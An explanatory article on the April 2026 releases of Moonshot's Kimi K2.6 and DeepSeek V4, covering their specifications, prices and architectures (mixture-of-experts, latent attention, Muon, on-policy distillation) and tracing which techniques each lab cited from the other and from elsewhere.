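# Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, and what their makers took from each other's published work

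## The two models and the week of their release

On Monday 20 April 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the large language model Kimi K2.6. On Friday 24 April, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a preview of its new model, DeepSeek V4. Commentators said the two labs' technical reports build on each other.

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023. It now has about 300 employees and a chatbot, Kimi, that shares its name with the models. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July of the same year. It has about 400 employees, and High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, owns and funds it. Both labs let anyone download their trained models. K2.6 succeeded Kimi K2.5, and V4 succeeded DeepSeek V3.2, which dated from December 2025.

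### How such a model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's parameters are the numbers it uses to make this calculation, most of them entries in large matrices, and training sets their values. K2.6 has about a trillion parameters.

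K2.6 and the larger V4 model both represent each token as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. K2.6 has 384 experts in nearly every layer. A small router network scores them for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. One additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token. The parameters used for any one token are called active parameters. K2.6 has 32 billion of them, about 3% of its total.

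The calculation per token depends on the active parameters, but the model's memory use depends on all of them, since the next token may need different experts. As a result, not everyone who can download such a model can run it. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, noted on the day of release that the larger V4 model's files total 865 gigabytes. He hoped to fit the smaller model, at 160 gigabytes, on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory by compressing it further.

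Attention requires computation and memory of its own, and much of the later argument depends on this. In standard attention, each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text goes on, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache instead of computing them again.

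The cache grows with every token. A common design stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each a vector of 128 two-byte numbers. That is 4,096 bytes per layer, or about 250 kilobytes per token across 61 layers. A text of a million tokens would then need about 250 gigabytes of cache for one user, on top of the memory for the model. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an explainer from the site where both labs post their models, puts V4's cache at roughly 2% of what such a design needs, which would be about 5 gigabytes.

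Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model and 32 trillion for the smaller, according to Song in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions, write code and use tools, through worked examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, each attempt receives an automatic score, and the model's parameters are adjusted to favour the attempts that did well. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different domains, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the Hugging Face page from which users download the model, outlines this procedure.

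According to its Hugging Face download page, *Kimi K2.6*, K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so its improvements over K2.5 must come from training. This also means that Moonshot had adopted any of DeepSeek's ideas in the architecture before that week in April.

### Specifications, licences and prices

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The context length in the table is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own output. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens.

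| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 (preview) | 24 April 2026 (preview) |
| Total parameters | about 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 43 |
| Experts per layer (selected for each token) | 384 (8) | 384 (6) | 256 (6) |
| Context length | 256K tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
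| Input | text, images, video | text | text |
| Licence | Modified MIT | MIT | MIT |
| Launch price, input | $0.95 | $1.74 | $0.14 |
| Launch price, output | $4.00 | $3.48 | $0.28 |

Published parameter counts differ slightly. Willison counted 1.1 trillion parameters for K2.6, which Moonshot rounds to 1 trillion, and he thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model yet by either count. DeepSeek lists V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters in its announcement and 285 billion in its separate model card (DeepSeek, 2026). The K2.6 release date comes from *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing 2026* (2026), on the price-tracking site Price Per Token.

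Anyone may download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model under a licence. Both labs call their models open source, which is a stronger claim, but they release the weights and some code, not the text on which they trained. DeepSeek's model card describes its pre-training data only as public material from the internet and material licensed from third parties. The MIT licence on V4 allows any use, including commercial use, as long as users keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's modified version also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

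Most users will never download either model. They use an API, which lets their software send text to the lab's computers, and pay by the token. The K2.6 prices in the table are listed on Kimi's developer platform, and Super Jarvis (2026), in *Kimi K2.6 Pricing*, read the same figures there on 21 April, the day after the release. Prices rose sharply from K2.5, which cost $0.60 for input and $3.00 for output. The V4 prices are those Willison took from DeepSeek's pricing page on 24 April.

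Willison called V4-Pro the cheapest of the larger frontier models, but he was comparing it with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and his table did not include K2.6. V4-Pro's output is cheaper than K2.6's, but its input costs nearly twice as much. At these prices, V4-Pro costs less only when a job produces more than about one and a half times as many tokens as it takes in. Few jobs do, and a coding assistant that reads many files to change a few lines takes in far more than it produces. Such an assistant also sends much of the same text repeatedly, and Moonshot charges $0.16 instead of $0.95 for repeated input that is still in the cache. V4-Flash is much cheaper than K2.6, at about a seventh of the price for input and a fourteenth for output.

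### What each lab stressed

Moonshot presented K2.6 as a model for long stretches of unattended work. It runs as an agent, repeatedly sending a command to a tool, such as a code editor or web browser, and receiving the result before issuing the next command. The launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes two coding runs in detail. In the first, K2.6 installed a small language model on a Mac and used Zig, an uncommon programming language, to rewrite the software that runs the model. Over 12 hours and more than 4,000 tool calls, it raised the speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens a second. In the second, it spent 13 hours on an eight-year-old open-source engine for matching financial trades. It tried 12 strategies for speeding up the engine and changed more than 4,000 lines of code, nearly tripling one measure of throughput and more than doubling another. Moonshot chose both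 examples and doesn't say how many runs failed, so they show what K2.6 has done at its best but not how often it succeeds.

The post's other theme is the agent swarm, in which the model divides a task among copies of itself, each with its own specialty, that work at the same time. Moonshot gives the limit as 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 with K2.5. In one of its examples, K2.6 used 100 sub-agents to match one CV with 100 jobs in California and returned a customised CV for each job.

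DeepSeek emphasized long context at low cost. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) welcomed readers to an "era of cost-effective 1M context length" and made a million tokens the default in all its services; Song gives 128K to 256K as the usual range for Chinese models at the time. A large window is of little use if it is too expensive to fill, so the efficiency figures matter more. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a context of a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

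These two emphases overlap, because an agent's long run is also a long text. Every tool result goes into the context, and every later token has to attend to it. In Moonshot's 12-hour run of 4,000 tool calls, K2.6's window of 262,144 tokens would have left about 65 tokens for each command and its result combined, so no single window can have held the whole run. In some of its tests, Moonshot handled overflow by keeping only the latest round of tool messages. DeepSeek also had agents in mind, and advertised V4 as working with coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode.

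DeepSeek's second theme was hardware. Because the United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China, Chinese labs have reason to want models that run on Chinese chips. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reported DeepSeek's statement that V4 had completed "inference adaptation" on Huawei's Ascend processors. Inference means running a finished model. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei announced support for V4 on its Ascend 950 line within hours, and that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model and withheld it from American chipmakers.

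It is less clear how far this amounts to independence from Nvidia. Baptista and Wang pointed out in another Reuters report that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used to train V4. Adapting a finished model to a chip takes much less work than training one on it. DeepSeek tested its method for spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the code it released for the method is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The text of its English-language announcement does not mention Huawei.

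### The preview and its paper

DeepSeek first released V4 as a preview, which it has since replaced. An updated V4-Flash came out in July. On 12 August, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found a new V4-Pro on sale through the API, and the weights followed later. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes this version as the official release that supersedes the preview. Moonshot also released a newer model, Kimi K3, in July. The specifications and prices above date from April, as do the documents on which the claim about borrowing is based.

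Those documents are of two kinds, model cards and technical reports. A model card is the short page that a lab publishes with the weights. It gives the specifications, test scores, licence and instructions for use, and it need not explain where anything came from. K2.6's card, for example, lists the attention mechanism only as "MLA", with no reference. The letters stand for multi-head latent attention, a method that DeepSeek published in 2024. A technical report is a research paper that explains how the lab built, trained and tested the model, often with equations, and cites earlier work, including that of competitors. Reports are therefore much more useful than cards for finding out what one lab took from another.

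DeepSeek published V4's technical report together with the weights, and Willison was already quoting from it on 24 April. arXiv, the server where researchers post papers, lists 26 April as the submission date, but the paper's identifier belongs to the June series, which suggests that the server made it public only then. Moonshot released K2.6 with the launch post and the model card. The card refers readers to the K2.5 technical report for the instructions Moonshot gave the model in some of its tests.

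## What the two labs' documents cite

The two labs' reports cite each other if earlier reports are counted along with those for the April models. DeepSeek published a report for V4, but Moonshot appears never to have published one for K2.6. Moonshot also released K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4, so the K2.6 documents could cite only DeepSeek's older work. DeepSeek drew about as much on work from ByteDance and OpenAI as it did on Moonshot's.

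### Whether K2.6 has a technical report

Moonshot links to a "Tech Blog" at the top of the Kimi K2.6 model card, but not to a paper. The launch post on Kimi doesn't link to a K2.6 report either. For technical detail, Moonshot mostly refers readers to its earlier models. K2.6 stores its parameters as four-bit integers using the same method as K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model from November 2025. It also alternates between reasoning and tool calls as K2 Thinking did.

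NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K2.6 for developers to try, lists a "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report" on its page for the model, but the link opens the K2.5 report, a paper from February 2026, two months before K2.6 came out. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a paper on the software around coding agents, cites the same address under the title "Kimi K2.5: Visual Agentic Intelligence". NVIDIA's page also gives the wrong release date for K2.6, 29 April instead of 20 April, and marks the size and collection of the training data as undisclosed.

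Moonshot names DeepSeek only once in the K2.6 model card and launch post, in a footnote that appears in both. The footnote is about BrowseComp, a test in which a model has to find obscure facts on the web. When a long search filled the context window, Moonshot cleared out the earlier tool results, using "the same discard-all strategy as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2". DeepSeek also used this strategy when it tested V4 on BrowseComp, so the footnote is useful for comparing the two scores. It doesn't credit DeepSeek for anything inside the model. Moonshot also left DeepSeek's models out of its results table, which compares K2.6 with K2.5 and with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

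That one footnote greatly understates how much K2.6 took from DeepSeek. The model uses DeepSeek's latent attention, inherited from K2 through K2.5. When Moonshot first described the design, in its July 2025 report on K2, it cited DeepSeek-V3 and wrote that K2's architecture was similar. The April documents don't repeat this credit, because Moonshot had no reason to explain again a design it had not changed.

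### Moonshot's work in V4's reference list

The reference list of V4's technical report has 103 entries, two of which are Moonshot's: the K2 report and "Muon is Scalable for LLM Training", a paper from February 2025. Twelve entries are DeepSeek's own work, ten are OpenAI's and at least three are from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. These totals are a poor measure of influence because they don't reflect how DeepSeek used each work. Eight of the ten OpenAI entries, for example, are for tests that DeepSeek ran on its models.

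DeepSeek cites the K2 report once, in the introduction, as one of four examples of recent open models. The other three come from MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek grants that these models "have advanced general capabilities", but argues that they all need too much computation for attention over very long texts. It uses K2 as an example of the problem that V4 is meant to solve, and takes no method from it.

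Moonshot's paper on Muon matters much more. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. DeepSeek used it for most of V4's parameters and cites Moonshot's paper six times. Four of those citations also include the 2024 article in which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, so Moonshot shares the credit with the inventors. In a fifth, DeepSeek says it is "Following Liu et al. (2025)" in shrinking the parameters slightly at every step and rescaling each update, so that it could keep the settings it had used with AdamW, long the standard optimizer. It then notes one step of the calculation that it does differently.

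The sixth citation is for a method that DeepSeek turned down. Moonshot had found that attention scores could grow out of control when it trained with Muon, and devised QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights responsible. DeepSeek explains that V4 doesn't need QK-Clip, because it normalises the queries and the stored entries before it compares them. (It cites the Muon paper here, although QK-Clip comes from the K2 report.)

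DeepSeek's use of the method in the Muon paper is the firmest evidence in either April release that one lab built on the other's research. DeepSeek trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters using the method, cited its source and listed its own changes. But DeepSeek cites papers by their authors without giving their employers, and never mentions Moonshot, so a newcomer to the field could read the whole report without learning that Moonshot was involved. The last three of the Muon paper's 28 authors, Y. Wu, X. Zhou and Z. Yang, are Moonshot's three founders.

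The total of two depends on whether one counts work that researchers did before they joined Moonshot. V4 marks the position of each token with rotary position embedding, a technique that DeepSeek credits to Jianlin Su and colleagues. Su developed it at another Chinese company but now works at Moonshot and is second author on the Muon paper.

K2.6 itself has no entry in the reference list, but it appears in the report as a competitor, and DeepSeek describes V4-Pro as "on par" with it on public tests of agents. The main results table has K2.6 scores for 19 tests. Twelve of them are identical to the figures on Moonshot's model card, so DeepSeek probably copied them. DeepSeek must also have read the card's footnotes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Moonshot's own table gives K2.6 34.7%, and a footnote adds that it scored 36.4% on the text-only questions. DeepSeek's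 table has 36.4%. The direct link between the two releases is therefore that DeepSeek quoted Moonshot's test results for comparison, which is different from building on its research.

Two other Moonshot papers that a reader might have expected to find are absent from V4's references. Both are about making attention more efficient over long texts, which is V4's main selling point. MoBA, from February 2025, is a form of sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the earlier text. Kimi Linear, from October 2025, replaces most of a model's attention layers with a kind that keeps a running state of fixed size.

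The absence of MoBA and Kimi Linear from DeepSeek's citations is weak evidence about whether its researchers had read them or learned from them, because DeepSeek also leaves out Native Sparse Attention, its own forerunner to V4's attention from February 2025. The method in that paper, like much of V4's attention, combines compressed entries, selected entries and a window of recent tokens.

Four-bit storage is a similar case. Both labs trained their models to work with four-bit parameters, which greatly reduces the memory the models need. Moonshot had done this with K2 Thinking five months before V4. DeepSeek cites a 2018 Google paper for the training method, a 2023 paper by Microsoft and several chipmakers for the number format, and OpenAI for the observation that the experts take up much of the memory. It does not mention Moonshot. Moonshot uses integers and DeepSeek uses floating-point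 numbers, so they may well have arrived at the idea separately.

The table lists the citations between the two labs up to the release of V4.

| Date | Citing document | Cited work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moonshot's K2 report | DeepSeek-V3 | Method adopted (architecture) |
| 20 April 2026 | K2.6 model card and launch post | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparison (same test setting) |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 report | Moonshot's Muon paper | Method adopted (optimizer) |
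| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 report | QK-Clip, cited to the Muon paper | Method rejected |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 report | Moonshot's K2 report | Mention |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 report | K2.6, with no entry in the reference list | Comparison |

### Where V4's other borrowed parts came from

DeepSeek built most of V4's framework on its own earlier models, including the design of the experts and the method for keeping them equally busy. It then added many techniques from elsewhere. In the report's conclusion, DeepSeek explains that it limited the risk of the new attention design by keeping "many preliminarily validated components and tricks", which made the architecture complicated. The next table shows the main borrowed parts apart from Muon.

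| Part of V4 | Work that DeepSeek credits | Origin of that work |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | ByteDance |
| Attention sink | Xiao and colleagues, 2024; gpt-oss, 2025 | MIT and Meta; OpenAI |
| SwiGLU clamping | gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI |
| On-policy distillation | Gu and colleagues, 2024; Lu, 2025 | Tsinghua University and Microsoft; Thinking Machines Lab |
| Hash routing | Roller and colleagues, 2021 | Facebook |
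| Several queries sharing one key and value | Shazeer, 2019 | Google |
| Predicting more than one token ahead | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024, among others | Meta |
| Computing while data travels between chips | Comet, 2025; FlashMoE, 2025 | ByteDance; Cornell University |

Hyper-connections are the closest parallel to Muon, because DeepSeek again started from another Chinese company's paper, changed part of the method and cited the original. In most language models, a residual connection carries each layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Researchers at ByteDance widened this path into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Around New Year 2026 it published a constrained version, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), which it then used in V4 with four streams.

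DeepSeek names three main upgrades in the report's abstract: the new attention, mHC and Muon. It developed the attention largely from its own work, started from a ByteDance idea for mHC, and relied on work by both Moonshot and the original inventors for Muon. By this measure, ByteDance contributed about as much to V4 as Moonshot did, although the commentary on that week in April was about Moonshot.

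OpenAI's contribution came through gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it released in August 2025. DeepSeek cites the gpt-oss model card in four places. One of them concerns the attention sink, which loosens a rule of standard attention. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, of which V4-Pro has 128 per layer. Because the weights normally add up to one, a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. V4 adds one more term, learned in training, to the sum that the scores are divided by:

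weight of entry j = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) + exp(z′))

Here the z's are the scores of the n entries, and z′ is the learned number for that head. Suppose there are four entries, each with a score of 0, so each adds 1 to the sum. Without the extra term, each entry has a weight of one quarter. If the extra term is 4, each has a weight of one eighth, and the weights add up to one half. A large enough extra term brings that total close to zero, so the head takes almost nothing from the text. DeepSeek credits the idea to gpt-oss and to a 2024 paper by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, who had studied how models put unneeded attention on the first few tokens of a text.

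DeepSeek used SwiGLU clamping to solve a more urgent problem, sudden jumps in V4's error during training. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. Each expert uses a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two computed quantities, so two large numbers produce a very large one. DeepSeek kept one quantity between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which limits the product to about 100. It cites gpt-oss for this use of clamping and two older papers for clamping in general. DeepSeek found that clamping removed the extreme values without making the model worse, but says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

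DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine V4's specialist models into one, entirely replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for V3.2. The combined model, called the student, writes an answer. At each token, a specialist model, called the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The method is called on-policy because the student learns from text it wrote itself, so training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. V4 had more than ten teachers, for subjects such as mathematics and coding.

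DeepSeek measures the gap between student and teacher with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. A token to which the student gives 50% and the teacher only 1% adds about 2 to the total, which is a heavy penalty. A token to which the student gives almost no probability adds very little, whatever the teacher's probability. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

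DeepSeek made this more exact. According to its report, earlier implementations usually estimated the gap from the one token the student had picked, which takes little compute but gives noisy results and can destabilise training. DeepSeek computes it over the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To make that practical, it stores each teacher's last internal vectors and recalculates the probabilities from them when needed.

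For on-policy distillation, DeepSeek credits a 2024 paper by Yuxian Gu and colleagues and a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company. V4's author list also includes a Yuxian Gu, probably the same person. If so, DeepSeek acquired some of its knowledge of the method by hiring one of the people who developed it. A reference list can't show that kind of transfer, or the one that came with Su's move to Moonshot.

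Some of the borrowing concerns how the model is run rather than how it is designed. When the experts are spread over many chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. ByteDance's Comet reduces the waiting by computing while data is in transit. DeepSeek cites Comet and Cornell's FlashMoE as inspiration for a finer-grained version, which divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips compute one wave, the tokens for the next are arriving and the results of the previous one are leaving. DeepSeek released the code for this version and measured general speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong systems that do not merge the steps in this way.

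Hash routing, which Facebook researchers proposed in 2021, is a smaller borrowing. In V4's first three layers, a fixed rule assigns each token to its experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary, so those layers don't need a trained router. DeepSeek used hash routing to replace the ordinary feed-forward networks in V3's first layers.

Most of the organisations in the table are American. The Chinese ones are ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and Moonshot should be added for Muon. Moonshot is one of several sources for V4, and an important one, because Muon affected the training of most of the model's parameters.

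### Citations in later reports

Moonshot published a report for its next model, K3, in July 2026, so other developers can cite K3 directly, which they could not do with K2.6. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line agents, cites both "Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence" and DeepSeek's report on V4.

In September, DeepSeek described a new model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), whose introduction cites the K3 report as a standard of comparison. DeepSeek rates V4.1-Flash as comparable to K3 in reasoning, and as better at visual reasoning and at reading professional charts. Unlike V4, V4.1-Flash accepts images as well as text, so the two labs now compete in an area that only Moonshot covered in April.

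DeepSeek also kept Muon, which it had adapted to its model in April, and by September it had adapted part of the new model to Muon. The image-processing component, DeepSeek-ViT, follows a standard design that usually begins with a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across the image. DeepSeek replaced the convolution with an ordinary matrix multiplication to make the component compatible with Muon, which operates on matrices.

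The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits none of the new architecture to Moonshot. Much of it continues DeepSeek's own work, including a revised mHC and Engram, a memory module that DeepSeek had published in January. The V4 report cites Engram only as a direction for future research, but V4.1-Flash includes it, with 196 billion parameters. The most radical change adapts YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, which DeepSeek names as its inspiration. The upper 20 of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers build their long-range cache from the output of the lower 20, which saves nearly half of the work of reading a long input.

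## Latent attention and experts, which Moonshot took from DeepSeek

Kimi K2.6 is in most respects an enlarged DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. Moonshot took V3's attention and its arrangement of experts for Kimi K2 in July 2025, changed several numbers, and kept the result in K2.5 and K2.6. The attention design makes the cache smaller, and the experts reduce the computation for each token. DeepSeek had already used both in its previous model, V2, and explains them in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

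### How latent attention works

V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer. Each head has its own keys and values, which are vectors of 128 numbers. Ordinary multi-head attention would store all of these for every token. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores one short vector per token, from which the layer can compute every head's key and value.

The table shows how an attention layer of V3 processes one token. Here h is the token's vector of 7,168 numbers as it enters the layer, and the capital letters are matrices that the model learns in training.

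| Step | Formula | Result | Stored in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the token's vector | c = D h | 512 numbers | Yes |
| Compute the key for head i | kᵢ = Kᵢ c | 128 numbers per head | No |
| Compute the value for head i | vᵢ = Vᵢ c | 128 numbers per head | No |
| Compute the position key | r = rotate(R h) | 64 numbers, shared by all heads | Yes |

The vector c is the latent vector that gives the method its name. DeepSeek calls D the down-projection, because it makes the vector shorter, and the matrices Kᵢ and Vᵢ up-projections. Together the keys and values of the 128 heads contain 32,768 numbers, but all of them are computed from the 512 numbers in c, so they can't vary freely. The method works only if the heads need much less information about each token than their keys and values could hold. DeepSeek reports that MLA performs about as well as ordinary multi-head attention. Its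 evidence comes from V2, but the comparisons in the V3 report test other parts of the model.

To process a new token, each head also needs a query. In MLA this has two parts, qᵢ with 128 numbers for the content and pᵢ with 64 numbers for the position. The head compares the query with an earlier token like this:

score = (qᵢ · kᵢ + pᵢ · r) / √192

The dot means multiplying the numbers of two vectors pair by pair and adding the results. The two parts of the query have 192 numbers in total, and dividing by √192, about 13.9, stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. After that, MLA works like standard attention, and one more matrix combines the results of all the heads into a vector of 7,168 numbers.

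DeepSeek also compresses the queries, to 1,536 numbers, before expanding them for the separate heads. The software never caches queries, so this saves memory only during training.

### Why position needs its own key

If the software had to rebuild every earlier token's keys whenever it produced a new token, MLA would save memory at a huge cost in computation. It can avoid this by changing the order of the multiplications:

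qᵢ · (Kᵢ c) = (Kᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

Here Kᵢᵀ is the matrix Kᵢ with its rows and columns swapped. On the left side, the software computes a key from every stored c and then compares it with the query. On the right side, it converts the query once, into a vector of 512 numbers, and compares that with every stored c. After 100,000 tokens, each head does one matrix multiplication instead of 100,000. For the values, the head can similarly average the stored vectors first and then apply Vᵢ to the average.

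Rotary position embedding would prevent this. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score reflects how far apart two tokens are. If DeepSeek rotated the keys kᵢ, a different rotation for each earlier token would come between the query and the matrix Kᵢ. The software could no longer convert the query once and use it for the whole text.

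DeepSeek solves this by leaving qᵢ and kᵢ unrotated and putting the position into pᵢ and r. All 128 heads share the same r, so this adds only 64 numbers to the cache.

The changed order requires more arithmetic, because each head now compares 512 numbers of content per earlier token instead of 128. This is usually worthwhile when a model is generating text, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

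### How much memory MLA saves

With V3's dimensions, ordinary multi-head attention would store a key and a value for each of 128 heads:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token and layer

MLA stores the latent vector and the position key:

512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer

This is a reduction of about 57 times, but few recent large models store a separate key and value for every head. A fairer comparison is with the common design from the first section, in which groups of heads share eight keys and eight values. The table gives the memory for all 61 layers at two bytes per number. The last column is for 128K tokens, the longest text V3 accepts.

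| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Memory per token | Memory for 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-head attention, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |
| Eight shared keys and values | 2,048 | 250 KB | 33 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

MLA needs a little over a quarter as much memory as the common design but still gives each head its own keys and values. K2.6 uses the same sizes as V3, 512 and 64, so its cache also takes 70 kilobytes per token. Filling its 262,144-token window would take about 18 gigabytes.

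### DeepSeek's experts

V3 has 256 routed experts, the ones that the router chooses from, in every layer except the first three. As in K2.6, each token uses eight of them and one shared expert. If u is the token's vector after attention, the layer computes:

output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

Here S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the selected experts, and the g's are their weights. The router compares u with a learned vector for each expert and converts each result into a score between 0 and 1. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum, so that the weights add up to one.

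Each expert has an inner vector of 2,048 numbers, one ninth of the 18,432 in the ordinary feed-forward networks of the first three layers. A token passes through eight routed experts and one shared expert, so their total width is the same as that of an ordinary network.

Small experts give the router more choice, since there are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 256. If DeepSeek had used 64 experts, each four times as wide, and selected two for each token, the parameter counts would have been the same, but there would have been only 2,016 possible pairs. The shared expert can learn what nearly every token needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialise.

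### Keeping the experts equally busy

A router can easily end up choosing the same experts repeatedly. Those experts then receive more training and become even better choices, while the others learn little. This imbalance also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips, and the chips with rarely chosen experts have to wait for the busy ones.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the model's prediction error during training. Training then has to reduce both, and a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount.

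Suppose the router has already chosen seven experts, and expert A scores 0.60 for the last place and expert B 0.57. If A has been overloaded and B underloaded for 20 steps, their biases are −0.02 and +0.02. Adding these to the scores gives 0.58 for A and 0.59 for B, so the router selects B. The bias affects only this selection, and the layer still uses B's original score of 0.57 when it combines the experts' outputs.

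DeepSeek tested the bias method against an auxiliary loss on two pairs of models. Each model in the larger pair had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 578 billion tokens. In that pair, the model trained with the bias method scored higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (46.3% against 40.2%), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (74.5% against 70.7%). It scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (67.2% against 68.3%). The bias method also did better on most of the other tests, in both pairs.

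A further experiment suggests that the bias method helped because it balances the experts over more text, not because it avoids a penalty. An auxiliary loss usually penalizes uneven use of the experts within each text. The bias method only balances them over a whole training batch, which contains thousands of texts, so a text about programming can rely heavily on a few experts. DeepSeek also trained small models of a billion parameters with an auxiliary loss that applied to the whole batch. Their final prediction error was 2.253, the same as with the bias method, against 2.258 with a penalty on each text. The results for models of three billion parameters followed the same pattern, so an auxiliary loss seems to work as well as the bias method if it applies to the whole batch.

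V3 also uses a very small auxiliary loss on each text to prevent extreme imbalance, although DeepSeek calls its strategy "auxiliary-loss-free".

### What Moonshot changed for K2

In its report on the model, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot sets out the differences from V3 in a table. The main rows are these:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
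| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts selected per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Experts in groups | Yes | No |

K2 is more than 50% larger than V3 but does less computation per token. Both differences result from adding experts and removing attention heads, and Moonshot supported each decision with experiments.

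Moonshot trained a series of small models to test the effect of the total number of experts. It varied that total but kept eight selected experts and one shared expert in each model. It calls the ratio of total to selected experts the sparsity, which is 32 for V3 and 48 for K2. More experts gave a lower prediction error for the same computation. To reach one particular level of error, a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much training computation as a model with a sparsity of 48. A model with a sparsity of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and one with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

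By Moonshot's figures, V3's ratio would have needed 15% more training computation than K2's. But K2's ratio requires more memory. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so 128 extra experts in each of 60 layers add about 340 billion, a third of K2's total. Each doubling of the ratio from 8 to 32 reduced the computation by a little under a fifth, with no sign that the gains were running out. Moonshot stopped at 48 because more experts make the model harder to train and run. It also had to assume that the pattern from its small models would hold for one with a trillion parameters.

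The number of attention heads matters most for long texts. DeepSeek had given V3 about twice as many heads as layers, to make better use of the chips' memory bandwidth. Moonshot calculated that going from 64 heads to 128 would increase K2's computation per token by 83% at a context of 128K tokens. This increase mattered because Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, which involves processing long texts.

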